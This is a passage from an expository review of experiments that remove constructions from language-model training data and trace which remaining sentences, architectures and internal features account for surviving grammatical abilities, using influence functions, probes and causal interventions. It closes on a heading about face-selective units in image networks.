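| Should I ever join?/*I should ever join | 27 → 22 | 37 → 29 |

A small drop in score does not always mean that a model kept the ability after filtering. In the last row, both architectures scored below chance even with the full data, so there was no ability for the filter to remove. Including such tests in an average makes filtering look less harmful than it is.

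In the first two rows, the architectures differ in opposite directions. Without subjects like "a sketch of lights", the LSTMs lost 23 points and the transformers 8. Without "ever" after "only", the transformers lost 29 points and the LSTMs 7. Both architectures were trained on the same remaining sentences with the same objective and optimizer, and the results are averages over five seeds, so the difference very probably comes from how the networks are built. But neither architecture is better in general at using indirect evidence, and the difference between their average drops was not statistically significant. The transformers were clearly better at predicting ordinary text, with a perplexity of 47 against 54, but this did not make them better at generalizing to the missing constructions.

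In most cases, Patil and colleagues could only name candidates for what the networks used in place of the missing sentences. Earlier work on "ever" and "any", described in Jumelet's *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), is more specific. Networks extended these words to environments in which they had never seen them by using a general property of those environments. "Nobody ate fruit" implies "Nobody ate apples", while "Somebody ate fruit" doesn't imply "Somebody ate apples". English allows "ever" mostly in environments of the first kind. Probes could recover this property from the networks' activations, and it correlated strongly with how acceptable the words were according to the networks. The ability to handle unseen environments seems to depend here on an identifiable feature, which the networks could learn from the environments that remained in the training data.

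### The case of "a beautiful five days"

*Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (Misra and Mahowald, 2024) examines a single unusual construction in more depth. English speakers normally say "five beautiful days", but they also accept "a beautiful five days", with a singular article in front of a plural noun. In a 100-million-word corpus of conversation, subtitles, books and encyclopedia articles, the researchers found only 2,448 examples among 11.5 million utterances, or 0.02 percent.

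They trained transformers with 97 million weights on the full corpus and on a copy without those examples, with three seeds for each. The test had 2,027 sentences that people had rated as clearly acceptable. For each sentence, a network had to score the correct phrase higher than four damaged versions: one with the adjective and number swapped, one without the article, one without the adjective and one without the number. Random guessing would get all four comparisons right 6.25 percent of the time.

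The full-data networks scored about 70 percent, and those that had never seen the construction scored 47 percent. The ability therefore partly survived.

To test whether the networks would have accepted almost any order of these words, Misra and Mahowald replaced the 2,448 examples with an order that English doesn't allow, as in "five beautiful a days". Networks trained on this corpus scored 37 percent on the order they had seen and 43 percent on "a beautiful five days", which they had not seen. Evidently, they learned more about the real construction from other English sentences than they learned about the invented one from thousands of examples.

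The filter may also have missed some examples. In a final hand check it found 17 of 18, and at that rate it would have missed about 140 in the whole corpus. To simulate 300 missed examples, the researchers changed that many real examples to one of the unnatural orders and left the rest alone. The networks hardly learned the unnatural order. This suggests that missed examples had little effect but doesn't prove it, because a network may learn more from an example that fits the rest of English than from one that doesn't.

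### Why remove something else as well

So far, the network's own preferences and the remaining sentences could each explain the 47 percent. A second removal takes out the suspected indirect evidence too and retrains the network. The explanations make the same prediction for the first removal but not for the second:

| Source of the surviving ability | Direct evidence removed | Related sentences removed too | Unrelated sentences removed too |
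|---|---|---|---|
| Related sentences, as this learner uses them | Survives | Weakens | Survives |
| The learner's preferences, without those sentences | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Examples that the filter missed | Survives | Survives | Survives |

If the ability weakens only when the related sentences are removed from the training data, those sentences contributed to it, and the architecture was not enough by itself. The network still needed a bias to make use of them.

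If an ability survives a second removal, the result is harder to interpret, because the ability may come from the network's preferences, from a leak, or from other related sentences that the experimenter didn't think of. A second removal is therefore much better at showing that data mattered than that they didn't.

Misra and Mahowald tried three kinds of related material:

- Phrases like "the beautiful five days", where the article is one that normally goes with plurals. There were 15,781 of these.
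- Phrases that treat a plural amount as one thing, such as "a few days" or "Five miles is a long way to go". There were 62,744.
- Phrases with an adjective straight after "a" or "an". These are about 15 times as common as phrases with a number there, and the researchers removed 571,874 of them to make the two equally common.

They added other text to each corpus so that all the networks saw the same number of tokens. As a control, they removed 571,874 utterances at random but kept the related material.

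Removing phrases like "the beautiful five days" made almost no difference, although they look most like the missing construction. Removing phrases that treat a plural amount as singular, such as "a few days" and "five miles is", made unseen examples of "a beautiful five days" 36.5 percent less likely on average. Making adjectives and numbers equally common after "a" also had a large effect. Removing text at random had a smaller effect than either change, so the loss of text cannot explain the results. The singular amounts are a sensible source of help because they give a learner reason to think that a plural amount can take a singular article.

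The effect of equalizing is less interesting because it also appeared in a 4-gram model, which predicts each word only from the three words before it. With fewer adjectives after "a", the words "a beautiful" become less likely wherever they occur. Removing the singular amounts had little effect on the 4-gram model, so its effect on the neural network probably depends on something more abstract than neighbouring words.

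Removing the related sentences had much less effect when the 2,448 direct examples stayed in the corpus. The two kinds of evidence can partly substitute for each other, so an experiment that removed only the related sentences would have underestimated their effect.

There is a gap in this evidence, however. For the first removal, the researchers counted how often a network preferred the correct phrase. For the second, they reported only the score of the correct phrase C:

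score(C) = [log P(C, given the words before it) − log P(C, from word frequencies alone)] / length of C

A fall in this score means that the network assigns a lower probability to "a beautiful five days", which doesn't necessarily mean that it treats the phrase as less grammatical. Suppose the score of the correct phrase falls from 3.0 to 2.2 while that of the version with the swapped words falls from 2.0 to 1.1. The correct phrase scores lower than before, but the network's preference for the correct order has grown from 1.0 to 1.1. Scoring the same minimal pairs again after the second removal would show whether this preference had weakened.

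The researchers also removed each kind of related material separately. A model might be able to learn the construction from either "a few days" or "a beautiful", just as a duckling can develop its preference from either the parental call or its own voice. If so, removing both together could have a larger effect than either result suggests. The experiment does show that the surviving ability depended partly on the data. It is still unknown how much of the 47 percent would remain without any related sentences.

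### Adding evidence about invented words

A result that seems to point the other way comes from adding evidence. Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, trained a small network on 16 million words of Wikipedia, into which they had inserted sentences with invented words. The network learned by filling in hidden words from the context on both sides. To see whether it would learn that someone called Wug is female, they tested it on "Wug has devoted herself" against "Wug has devoted himself", after one of three kinds of training sentence:

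- Direct evidence, the test sentence itself: "Wug has devoted herself."
- Lexically indirect evidence, with the same structure and other words: "Wug is painting herself."
- Syntactically indirect evidence, with a different structure: "Wug judges her work."

Oba and colleagues did this for seven grammatical phenomena, with between 0 and 100 exposures to each invented word. Direct evidence generally helped. Lexically indirect evidence worked more slowly than direct evidence for about half the phenomena and failed for the others. Syntactically indirect evidence hardly ever worked. They concluded that language models, at least at this small scale, don't use indirect evidence as people do.

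But in Patil's filtering experiments, the networks already knew the words "sketch" and "lights" and had to handle them in a new construction, whereas Oba's network had to learn the properties of a new word. If direct evidence is whatever contains the thing to be learned, then "Wug is painting herself" is direct evidence of Wug's gender, and a network that can't learn from it is slow at learning words.

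One of the researchers' checks supports this reading. The invented words were artificial tags with no plural ending, and the network scored between 47 and 62 percent with them on three kinds of agreement. When the researchers instead used realistic made-up nouns that took an "s" in the plural, it scored 81 to 91 percent without having seen the nouns before. The network had evidently learned from other nouns what a plural "s" means for agreement and applied this to the new ones. This is substantial lexical generalization for the same small network, though it doesn't involve a new construction.

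One failure came from the syntactically indirect sentences. To teach the network that "wug" is a verb with an object, the researchers used sentences like "Every lion hunts what no prey can wug". These sentences contain the necessary evidence, since a human reader understands "what" as the object of "wug". Before the network had seen the word, it chose the version with an object about 90 percent of the time, but it did so less and less often as it saw more of these sentences. It had probably learned only that "wug" comes last.

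### Could leftover word patterns explain survival?

If networks pick up patterns like "wug comes last", the filtered networks may also pass their tests by using short word sequences that the filters left behind. Jumelet, who helped lead the filtered-corpus study, also studied the order of adjectives, as in "big red" against "red big". He found that the training data directly explained much of the networks' behaviour, and that the networks generalized poorly outside familiar contexts. He asks whether a closer analysis of the training text would also explain the apparent generalizations in the filtering experiments, or whether adjective order is a special case because it concerns neighbouring pairs of words.

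The explanation seems to differ from test to test. For "Tara thinks that she/herself sounded like Wayne", a network needs to have learned only that "herself" seldom comes directly before a verb like "sounded", so perfect accuracy after filtering is unsurprising. For "No man has revealed more than/at least 5 forks", a network could succeed without using the negation if it had learned that "more than 5" is more common than "at least 5". A companion test keeps "at most" in both sentences and changes the first word, as in "An/*No actor arrived at at most 6 lakes". The networks trained on the full data scored only 53 and 55 percent on that test, which suggests that they had never learned the restriction.

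In "A sketch of lights doesn't appear", by contrast, the nearest noun favours the wrong verb. The filtered transformers still chose "doesn't" in 74 percent of pairs, so they can't have been relying mainly on neighbouring words. The LSTMs' 58 percent is much easier to explain that way. Even the transformers might have used a shortcut, such as making the verb agree with the first noun, which also works in simple sentences. So their success is good evidence that they generalized beyond local patterns, but weaker evidence that they learned which noun is the subject.

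The results for "a beautiful five days" are also hard to explain by short word sequences, because models that predict a word from only the one or three words before it scored 0 percent even when trained on the full corpus. People accept "a beautiful five days" but not "a blue five pencils", because "blue" describes each pencil and not the group. The networks without direct evidence showed the same pattern, although their training data contained neither kind of phrase.

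An experimenter can check whether short word sequences explain the network's success by training an n-gram model on the same filtered corpus. If the n-gram model passes the test too, the network's success is no evidence of anything deeper. If the n-gram model fails, the network may still be using patterns of word classes, such as "article, adjective, number, noun". That would still be a modest kind of generalization, since the network has to treat different words as instances of the same class.

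### Four classic cases on child-sized data

Patil and colleagues trained their models on Wikipedia, and most of the constructions they tested were not the ones linguists usually cite in the poverty-of-the-stimulus debate. The *Unified Assessment* instead uses mostly transcribed speech and simple stories, in training corpora of 10, 30 and 50 million words. It tests constructions that linguists do usually cite: question formation, reflexive pronouns, the contraction "wanna", and "islands", the phrases from which English speakers can't extract a question word, as in "\*Who did he trust Jack after seeing?"

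The researchers filtered out direct evidence only for questions and reflexives, since they could not identify any for the other two. They also made a matching corpus with the direct evidence put back at its natural rate. The accuracies, in percent and averaged over three seeds for the networks, were:

| | Questions, 10M words | Questions, 50M | Reflexives, 10M | Reflexives, 50M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
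| Transformer, filtered | 56 | 54 | 53 | 65 |
| Transformer, evidence put back | 55 | 54 | 53 | 62 |
| LSTM, filtered | 53 | 46 | 50 | 55 |
| 5-gram model, filtered | 61 | 57 | 45 | 43 |

For both phenomena, the transformers did about as well without direct evidence as with it. On questions, the filtered transformers scored 54 to 56 percent, which was above chance by a statistically significant margin but still meant they had learned very little. Restoring the direct evidence didn't help them, and a 5-gram model, which has no grammar and sees only the four preceding words, did slightly better. We can therefore conclude almost nothing from the result for questions about whether indirect evidence can replace direct evidence, because these networks had barely acquired the ability from either.

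The reflexives are more informative because short sequences don't explain the transformers' success. The 5-gram model stayed below chance, while the transformers improved with more text. Most of the improvement came on one of the two types of test, pairs like "The boy said the girl likes herself/*himself", where filtered transformers reached 80 percent. Matching the pronoun to the nearest noun would be enough to get these right. On the other type, such as "The boy said the girl's dad likes himself/*herself", they scored 50 percent. They had learned something about reflexives from indirect evidence, but not the full rule that linguists describe.

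Six-year-olds get about 89 percent right on comparable tests with reflexives, while the transformers reached 73 percent after training on 100 million words of unfiltered text. The comparison is rough because children act out sentences or answer questions instead of assigning probabilities. Still, the gap means the transformers' results show only that some of the knowledge can be learned without built-in grammar, not that all of it can be learned as efficiently as children learn it.

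The choice of training text can matter a lot when direct evidence is missing altogether, as with "wanna." English allows "Who do you want to laugh?" but not "*Who do you wanna laugh?" The test compares the unacceptable sentence with an acceptable one, "When do you wanna laugh?" Transformers trained on 10 million words of the child-like corpus scored 78 percent. Transformers trained on the same amount of Wikipedia, where "wanna" hardly occurs, had the opposite preference and scored 26 percent. But the 5-gram model scored almost as high as the first group, at 77 percent, after training on the child-like corpus, so the preference may come from familiar word sequences rather than a rule about contraction.

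The researchers then kept the filtered 10-million-word corpus and changed the learner in three ways. One network first trained on strings of nested brackets, to bias it toward nested structure. In a second, grammatical trees from a parser guided attention. A third gave less weight to distant words early in training, to imitate a child's limited memory. The trees helped most on broad grammar tests, and also helped with questions and reflexives. Brackets combined with the memory limit helped with islands. No change helped consistently with all four phenomena.

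Because the text is the same for every network, these comparisons show that bias affects what a network learns from indirect evidence, and that a bias that helps with one construction may help little with another. The network with trees is weaker evidence than the others because, like McCoy's tree-shaped networks, it also had extra information about the sentences.

### Two fluffy dogs

The most recent case concerns a word-order preference that people also have. English speakers say "two fluffy dogs", not "fluffy two dogs". One explanation is that "fluffy" describes the dogs, while "two" counts the fluffy dogs, so the adjective belongs closer to the noun in meaning. Linguists call an order "scope-homomorphic" if it reflects this nesting. In one sample of 576 languages, 82 percent had such an order. In experiments with invented languages, people who had learned only phrases with one modifier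 also favoured such an order when they first had to combine two, even when following their native language would have led to a different order.

Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, studied a similar situation in transformers. They considered three kinds of modifier, which were demonstratives such as "these", numbers, and adjectives. About 148,000 of six million Wikipedia sentences had a noun with more than one of these kinds. They rewrote those sentences so that each noun kept only one modifier. "These two dogs" would become "these dogs" in one version and "two dogs" in another. They then trained networks of three sizes, with five seeds each, and tested them on 150 pairs of phrases with two modifiers.

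The smallest networks preferred the human-like order in 76 percent of pairs, the middle size in 73 percent and the largest in 70 percent. The preference was strongest for a demonstrative with a number, at 94 percent in the two smaller sizes, and weakest for a demonstrative with an adjective, the combination for which people typically show the strongest preference. The networks therefore share the general human preference but not its details, which is some reason to doubt that it has the same source in both.

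Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld looked for that source in the remaining text. An existing theory holds that learners put adjectives next to the noun because adjectives are more strongly associated with particular nouns than numbers or demonstratives are. This was true of the training corpus on average, but the strength of association between individual pairs of words predicted the networks' choices correctly only 52 to 54 percent of the time. The choices were therefore not based on how strongly each word is associated with each noun. The networks may still have learned that adjectives as a class belong near nouns, which a test of individual pairs can't rule out.

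The researchers also searched for phrases with a demonstrative before a number that the filter would have missed, such as "those two were very fast", and found none. However, their filter didn't count "the" as a modifier, so phrases like "the two dogs" remained in the corpus and are an obvious candidate for indirect evidence. A network that had learned that "these" appears in the same places as "the" could infer "these two dogs". This would fit the very strong preference for demonstratives before numbers, but it can't be the whole explanation, because phrases like "the fluffy dogs" also remained, yet the preference for "these fluffy dogs" was the weakest.

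Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld argue that the preference can emerge without strong innate constraints. That seems right as a claim about possibility, as long as "innate constraints" means constraints specific to language. But they did not do a second removal, so we can't determine from their experiment how much of the preference comes from the remaining text and how much from the networks' own bias.

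One could start by removing phrases in which "the" comes before a number from the training data. If the network's preference for "these two dogs" then weakened, that preference had depended on those phrases. Reversing the phrases, so that the corpus contained "two the dogs" throughout, would reveal more. A network that learns the order from the data should then start to prefer "two these dogs", while one with a strong architectural bias toward the usual order should keep preferring "these two dogs".

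## Finding out which remaining data did the work

Misra and Mahowald had to guess which sentences might help a network accept "a beautiful five days" before they could remove them. Searching the whole corpus would make that guess unnecessary.

The most direct method is to leave out each sentence in turn, retrain the network, and measure the ability again. Dai and colleagues needed about 23 hours on a powerful processor for each training run, and their corpus had 2.4 million sentences, so this would take one processor more than 6,000 years. They instead used influence functions, which estimate the effect of each sentence from an already trained network.

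### Estimating the effect of one sentence

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, trace the technique to statistical work of the 1970s. Suppose training has found the weights that minimise the average loss over N sentences, where the loss measures prediction error. Let f be whatever we want to explain, such as the network's preference for the right verb. The estimate then takes four steps:

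1. At the minimum, the slope of the average loss is zero for every weight.
2. If sentence i counts for slightly less, by an amount ε, the slope changes by −εgᵢ. Here gᵢ is the training gradient, a list of how fast the loss on that sentence changes with each weight.
3. The weights shift until the slope is zero again. The Hessian H, a table of the curvature of the average loss, gives the size of this shift, which is about εH⁻¹gᵢ.
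4. The query gradient q lists how fast f changes with each weight, so f changes by about εqᵀH⁻¹gᵢ. Removing the sentence altogether means setting ε to 1/N.

The result is

f(without sentence i) − f(with it) ≈ (1/N) qᵀH⁻¹gᵢ

A sentence has a large influence if learning from it changes the weights that f depends on. The inverse Hessian amplifies directions in which the average loss is nearly flat, because the other sentences barely constrain the weights in those directions.

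A model with a single weight shows how accurate the estimate can be. Its weight w is fitted to ten numbers that average 5, one of which is 14, with a loss of ½(w − t)² for each number t. The best w is 5 and the curvature is 1. For the number 14, the gradient is 5 − 14 = −9, so by the formula, leaving it out should change w by about −0.9, to 4.1. The exact value after refitting is 4, the average of the other nine numbers.

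Neural networks violate the formula's assumptions, since they have many minima and training usually stops before reaching one. Bae and colleagues found that the estimates often match real retraining poorly, and they divided the mismatch into five parts. First, retraining starts from random weights, while the formula starts from the trained ones. Second, a term that researchers add to make H invertible also keeps the weights close to their trained values. Third, training was incomplete, so some of the change on retraining comes from training for longer. The last two parts, the straight-line approximation and the approximate arithmetic, were much smaller than the first three for most networks.

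The estimates did closely match what Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response. To compute it, one takes the finished network, makes one example count for less, and adjusts the weights while penalising changes to the weights and to the network's other predictions. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts the same interpretation for large language models and approximates the Hessian. Some approximation is unavoidable, because the full Hessian for a network of 67 million weights has about 4.5 quadrillion entries.

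A rearing study shows what a network learns when it is trained from the start without a particular sentence, while the influence score describes a small adjustment to a network that is already trained. The two methods could give different results for a sentence that mattered early in training if many later sentences provided the same evidence.

Retraining on identical data with a different seed gives a different network, so there is no single answer to what would have happened without a given example. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore ask how removing an example changes the distribution of networks that training might produce. They show that influence functions can approximate this change without assuming that the training loss has a single minimum. In one of their small examples, removing a data point changed the average prediction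 only modestly but made the retrained networks disagree much more. For networks like McCoy's, whose choice of rule depended on the seed, a training sentence might therefore affect how often networks of a given design adopt a rule, as well as how strongly.

Influence scores can suggest which training examples produced a feature, but they can't confirm it. In a controlled evaluation, Sindlinger and colleagues found that high-scoring examples are relevant on average but do not always contain the property being studied. A researcher still has to remove the suspected sentences and retrain the model to test whether they produced the feature.

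### Removing 60,000 influential sentences

Dai and colleagues did this for the 15 grammatical phenomena that Patil's team had filtered. They trained five reference networks on the full corpus, all transformers with about 67 million weights that differed only in their starting values. For each phenomenon, they used some minimal pairs to calculate influence and kept the others for the final test.

Accuracy could not serve as f, because it jumps when a pair flips from wrong to right and is flat everywhere else. They used a smooth loss based on the margin m between the two sentences of a pair:

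loss = −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

The gradient of this loss weights each pair by σ(−m). A pair that the network gets right by a margin of 4 has a weight of only 0.02, compared with 0.5 for an undecided pair, so the search concentrates on weak preferences. They also divided each sentence's score by a measure of the size of its gradient, because a few sentences with very large gradients would otherwise dominate the ranking.

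They then ranked all the training sentences, set aside those that the phenomenon's filter marked as direct evidence, and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5 percent of the corpus. They removed these sentences and retrained. For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. Here are some of the accuracies, in percent, averaged over five networks:

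| Phenomenon | Full corpus | Random sentences removed | Influential sentences removed | Extra drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural subjects and verbs | 93 | 93 | 90 | 3.2 |
| "A sketch of lights doesn't/*don't appear" | 90 | 90 | 80 | 9.7 |
| "Tara thinks that she/*herself sounded like Wayne" and similar pairs | 94 | 94 | 83 | 11.7 |
| "Ever" after "only" | 82 | 84 | 42 | 41.9 |
| "It's herself who Karen criticized/*criticized Karen" | 55 | 51 | 6 | 44.4 |

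Removing the influential sentences lowered scores more than removing random ones for all 15 phenomena in all five networks. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 points, with a median of about 12. Removing the 60,000 sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the test pairs lowered scores less than removing the influential ones, so the influential sentences mattered not only because they shared words with the test pairs.

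The drop in accuracy was also fairly specific to each phenomenon. Removing a phenomenon's own influential sentences lowered its accuracy by a median of 11.4 points, while removing another phenomenon's influential sentences lowered it by a median of 0.3 points.

This is strong evidence that the ranking finds sentences that affect the tests, but weaker evidence that the networks learned grammar from them, because the largest drops go below chance. A network that had only lost an ability should fall to 50 percent, but accuracy on the last row fell to 6 percent, so the retrained networks consistently preferred the wrong sentence. The selection method may explain this. Some sentences in the corpus push a preference one way and others push it the opposite way, so removing only the strongest on one side leaves the other side with more influence. Dai and colleagues similarly suggest that, for poorly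 learned phenomena, the removal may only shift preferences for the particular sentence frames in the test. Removing the 60,000 sentences that most strongly support an arbitrary preference with no basis in grammar would show how large a drop this kind of selection produces by itself.

Five phenomena ended below 50 percent, including one that had started there. The other ten, which are easier to interpret, stayed above chance but lost 3.2 to 17.4 points more than they did with random removal. The selected sentences therefore contributed to these abilities but were not their only source.

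Dai and colleagues removed one group of sentences at a time, so the retrained networks had still seen the direct evidence. The effect might be larger in the full second removal, which takes out both groups, as it was for "a beautiful five days". The ranking also came from networks that had seen the direct evidence. A network that had never been trained on a subject like "a sketch of lights" might draw on different sentences, and finding those would require calculating influence in the filtered network.

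### What the influential sentences look like

The selected sentences shared slightly more vocabulary with the test pairs than the random sentences did, by a factor of 1.15 to 1.33. They resembled the missing constructions in structure much more often, at a median of 4.7 times the random rate across the 11 phenomena where the comparison was possible (range 1.3 to 62).

One test measures whether a network makes "themselves" agree with a subject that has a relative clause attached, as in "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves". One of the most influential training sentences for this test was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has a prepositional phrase in place of the relative clause. The network could have learned from this sentence that a reflexive agrees with its subject, or that it agrees with the nearest noun, since "personalities"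 is the nearest noun and is plural. Knowing that a sentence was influential therefore isn't enough to identify which of its properties the network learned from.

Related phenomena shared more of their influential sentences than unrelated phenomena did. The average overlap was 11.7 percent for phenomena in the same category of the BLiMP test collection and 5.8 percent for phenomena in different categories. Two random sets of this size would overlap by about 2.5 percent. When Dai and colleagues grouped the phenomena by overlap alone, they recovered three of the five categories that contain more than one phenomenon: determiner-noun agreement, subject-verb agreement, and reflexives. The two phenomena involving quantifiers overlapped by only 5.0 percent. One pair from different categories overlapped by 14.1 percent, probably because the test sentences for both contain relative clauses.

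The study has several limits, most of which Dai and colleagues state themselves. It covers only small networks of one architecture, trained on one English corpus, and the choice of 60,000 is somewhat arbitrary. Influence functions can also underrate redundant data. If a thousand sentences provide the same evidence, each may get a low score even though the group is important.

They also didn't check by hand how much direct evidence the filters had missed and the influential group now contained. They expect little, because the filters tend to remove too much rather than too little. But any direct examples the filters missed would tend to rank as influential. For the test with "There aren't many/*all lights darkening", nearly a third of the known direct examples were among the 60,000 most influential sentences, which make up only 2.5 percent of the corpus. If missed examples rank like known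 ones, nearly a third of them would be there too. Reading a few hundred of the top sentences for each phenomenon would therefore be a much better check than reading a random sample of the filtered corpus.

### Looking inside filtered networks

If the influential sentences helped a network handle a missing construction, the network might have built one representation that it uses for both the sentences and the construction, or it might have learned separate rules that happen to give the right answer. To find out which, a researcher has to look inside a network trained on filtered text.

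In *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing*, Jumelet, Denić and colleagues (2021) removed every sentence containing any of 40 expressions like "ever" and "any", then trained five LSTMs on the rest. English mostly restricts these expressions to environments with a particular property, the one that lets "Nobody ate fruit" imply "Nobody ate apples". A probe for this property was 95 percent accurate on the filtered networks, against 97 percent on networks trained on the full corpus. The researchers also trained the probe on eight kinds of environment and tested it on a ninth, so that it could not succeed by memorising words like "nobody". Its accuracy on the filtered networks was then between 57 and 95 percent, depending on the kind left out. The networks therefore still developed the feature without seeing the words whose use depends on it.

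A second experiment tested whether networks use the feature to handle a missing case. This time the researchers removed "ever", "any" and the rest from only one kind of environment, such as after adverbs like "rarely". An LSTM's output layer stores a direction for each of its 50,000 words, and a word becomes more probable as the hidden state moves in that direction. The researchers ranked all the words by how closely their directions matched the probe's. If the network chooses "ever" by the same feature that the probe detects, "ever" should rank near the top, and otherwise it should rank around 25,000. The typical ranks and the accuracies on minimal pairs were:

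| Environment | Rank, full corpus | Rank, filtered | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverbs ("rarely") | 14 | 35 | 88% | 81% |
| Negation ("not") | 28 | 1,152 | 82% | 69% |
| Simple questions ("Did the boy ever listen?") | 14,124 | 28,670 | 72% | 68% |

For adverbs, the networks seem to have extended a shared feature to an environment in which they had never seen these words. The link to a shared feature is weaker for negation and absent for simple questions. Yet accuracy on simple questions hardly fell, so the networks must have had another way of getting the right answers. Networks can therefore keep two abilities after the same kind of filtering through different mechanisms, which we could not tell from accuracy alone.

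This evidence is correlational because the researchers compared directions without changing any activations. Jumelet and colleagues also leave open whether the networks had learned which inferences are valid or had learned some other property these environments share.

### Moving a feature from one construction to another

In a causal test, researchers change the activation and observe the output. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, applied one to sentences such as "I know who the man liked." Here "who" is the object of "liked" but comes before it, which leaves a gap after the verb, so the sentence can end there. After "I know that the man liked", a network should expect an object such as "him". Linguists call "who" the filler, and fillers and gaps also occur in clefts ("It was the boy that the man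 liked"), relative clauses and several other constructions.

Let s be the network's activations for the sentence with a filler, b its activations for the sentence without one, and a a direction of length 1. The intervention replaces b with

b + ((s − b)·a)a

which copies the amount of a from the first sentence into the second and leaves everything else alone. If b is (2, 1), s is (5, 3) and a is (1, 0), the result is (5, 1). The researchers trained a on pairs from one construction until the swap made the network expect a gap. They then used the same direction on other constructions.

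In Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion weights, directions transferred among seven constructions much better than to two control tasks. Transfer was weaker between a sentence about a person and one about a thing, and between sentences with one clause and sentences with two. Directions tended to transfer from common constructions to rare ones. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that rare constructions appear too seldom in training for networks to develop separate mechanisms for them, so networks rely on the mechanisms for similar, more common ones. If they are right, this would explain how sentences without a construction can help a network handle it.

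Rozner and Shain (2026), in *Perturbation*, object that the method trains a direction to produce the effect it is meant to detect, and that earlier researchers got substantial effects from it even in networks with random weights. They add that some constructions share the same possible answers, so a direction that only made a full stop more likely would appear to transfer between them. One of the original controls partly addresses this last objection, because it used the same two answers and showed little transfer, but it differed from the target sentences in other ways.

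Their own test requires no search for a direction. They trained Pythia briefly on a single example, so that it predicted "him" after "I know who the man liked", and measured how far this error spread to other sentences. Every test sentence had a different answer from the training example, and the researchers compared each one with a nearly identical sentence that had no gap. In the trained network the error spread mainly to other constructions with gaps, and in an untrained one it did not spread. Up to step 512 of Pythia's original training, the error spread equally to sentences with and without gaps, and by step 2,000 the spread had begun to differ between them. This makes the original conclusion much more secure. It also bears on the question about indirect evidence, because it shows directly that learning from one construction changes how the network handles another.

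The networks in these experiments had seen vast amounts of text. In *Filling in the Mechanisms*, Desai and Nair (2026) applied the method of Boguraev's team to a smaller transformer trained on about 100 million words of the sort a child might encounter by age 12. They measured transfer between questions ("What did the student read?") and sentences like "The author, the teacher liked", which are rare in speech to children. Transfer was close to zero after one million tokens, weak after ten million and strong after 100 million, although it was always stronger within a construction than between the two. Because transfer was almost absent after one million tokens, the method alone is unlikely to have produced the later result.

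Desai and Nair also describe an earlier experiment that had the opposite result. Researchers gave LSTMs extra training examples of one construction with gaps, and the networks got no better at other constructions with gaps. The two experiments differ in architecture, training data and what they measured, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

None of the experiments on fillers and gaps removed a construction from the original training data. A rearing study could remove every sentence like "The author, the teacher liked", retrain the network, and test whether a direction found using ordinary questions still works on the removed sentences. If it did, and if also removing the questions weakened both the direction and the network's ability to handle the construction, the researchers would have traced the effect of indirect evidence in the corpus through the network to its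 behaviour.

### Tracing a part of the network to its data

Researchers can also calculate influence on a component of the network instead of on the network's answers. In the formula, q becomes the gradient of a measurement of that component. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) did this for induction heads, parts of a transformer that continue repeated patterns. If "A B" occurred earlier in the text and "A" appears again, an induction head makes "B" more likely.

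In Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights, the most influential training samples were often very repetitive, like computer code or lists of database entries. When researchers stopped the models from learning from these samples, at most 10 percent of the total, induction heads formed later. Repeating the samples made the heads form sooner, but repeating random samples made no difference.

Chen and colleagues call the influential samples necessary, but their other results suggest that "helpful" would be more accurate. The heads eventually reached about the same strength with or without those samples. They even continued to develop when the researchers blocked learning from a random 95 percent of all samples during the critical period. The repetitive text affected how fast the heads formed, but almost any large body of text seems enough to produce them. An experimenter who removed the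 influential samples and stopped training early would have seen weaker heads and might have concluded that the heads depend on computer code.

### When the same sentence matters to only one architecture

Even when removing certain sentences weakens an ability, it is a mistake to conclude that the architecture made no difference. A small example shows why. Two networks each receive one training example, with inputs (0, 1) and correct answer 1. The first computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the second uses a single weight for both inputs, w(x₁ + x₂). All weights start at zero. After training, the outputs for the new input (1, 0) are:

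| | With the training example | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate weights | 0 | 0 |
| One shared weight | 1 | 0 |

In the first network, the example changes only w₂, while the new output depends only on w₁. The query and training gradients have no weight in common, so the example's influence is zero. In the second network, both gradients involve the same single weight. An experimenter who studied only the second network would find that removing the example destroys the ability and would correctly conclude that the data mattered, but replacing the architecture also destroys the ability.

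A sentence's influence therefore depends on the network being trained, because every term on the right of the formula except N does. The sentences that are influential for one architecture may not be for another. Patil's results suggest that this happens in practice, since transformers and LSTMs trained on the same remaining text did well on different missing constructions.

Desai and Nair make the bolder claim that models of human learning need biases specific to language. Their evidence is that children show some sensitivity to fillers and gaps by about 18 months, long before they have heard as many words as the network needed. This comparison suggests that children learn more from each sentence than this transformer does, but it doesn't show that the difference is specific to language. Children also see what people are talking about and take part in conversations, and a more general bias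 might be enough.

Dai's five networks all had the same architecture, so the experiment cannot show how much the list of influential sentences depends on it. Researchers could test this by calculating one list for a transformer and another for an LSTM, then training both architectures without each list in turn. If each network got worse mainly when its own list was removed, the architecture would have helped determine which sentences counted as evidence. If removing either list harmed both networks equally, the difference between the two architectures would matter little, although they might still share a bias that a third kind of learner lacks.

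## Face-selective units in untrained, face-deprived and ordinary networks

Dai's experiment traced abilities to the remaining data, but it couldn't show what the architecture contributed. Studying an untrained network of the same design can help show this. For faces, researchers have studied untrained networks, networks trained on photographs without faces, and networks trained on ordinary photographs.

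The two main experiments were published in 2021 and used AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that neuroscientists often compare with the monkey visual system. In both, parts of the network responded more strongly to faces than to other images, although the network had never been trained on faces. One team concluded that such selectivity can be innate, and the other that it comes from experience with other objects.

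### Face units in a network with random weights

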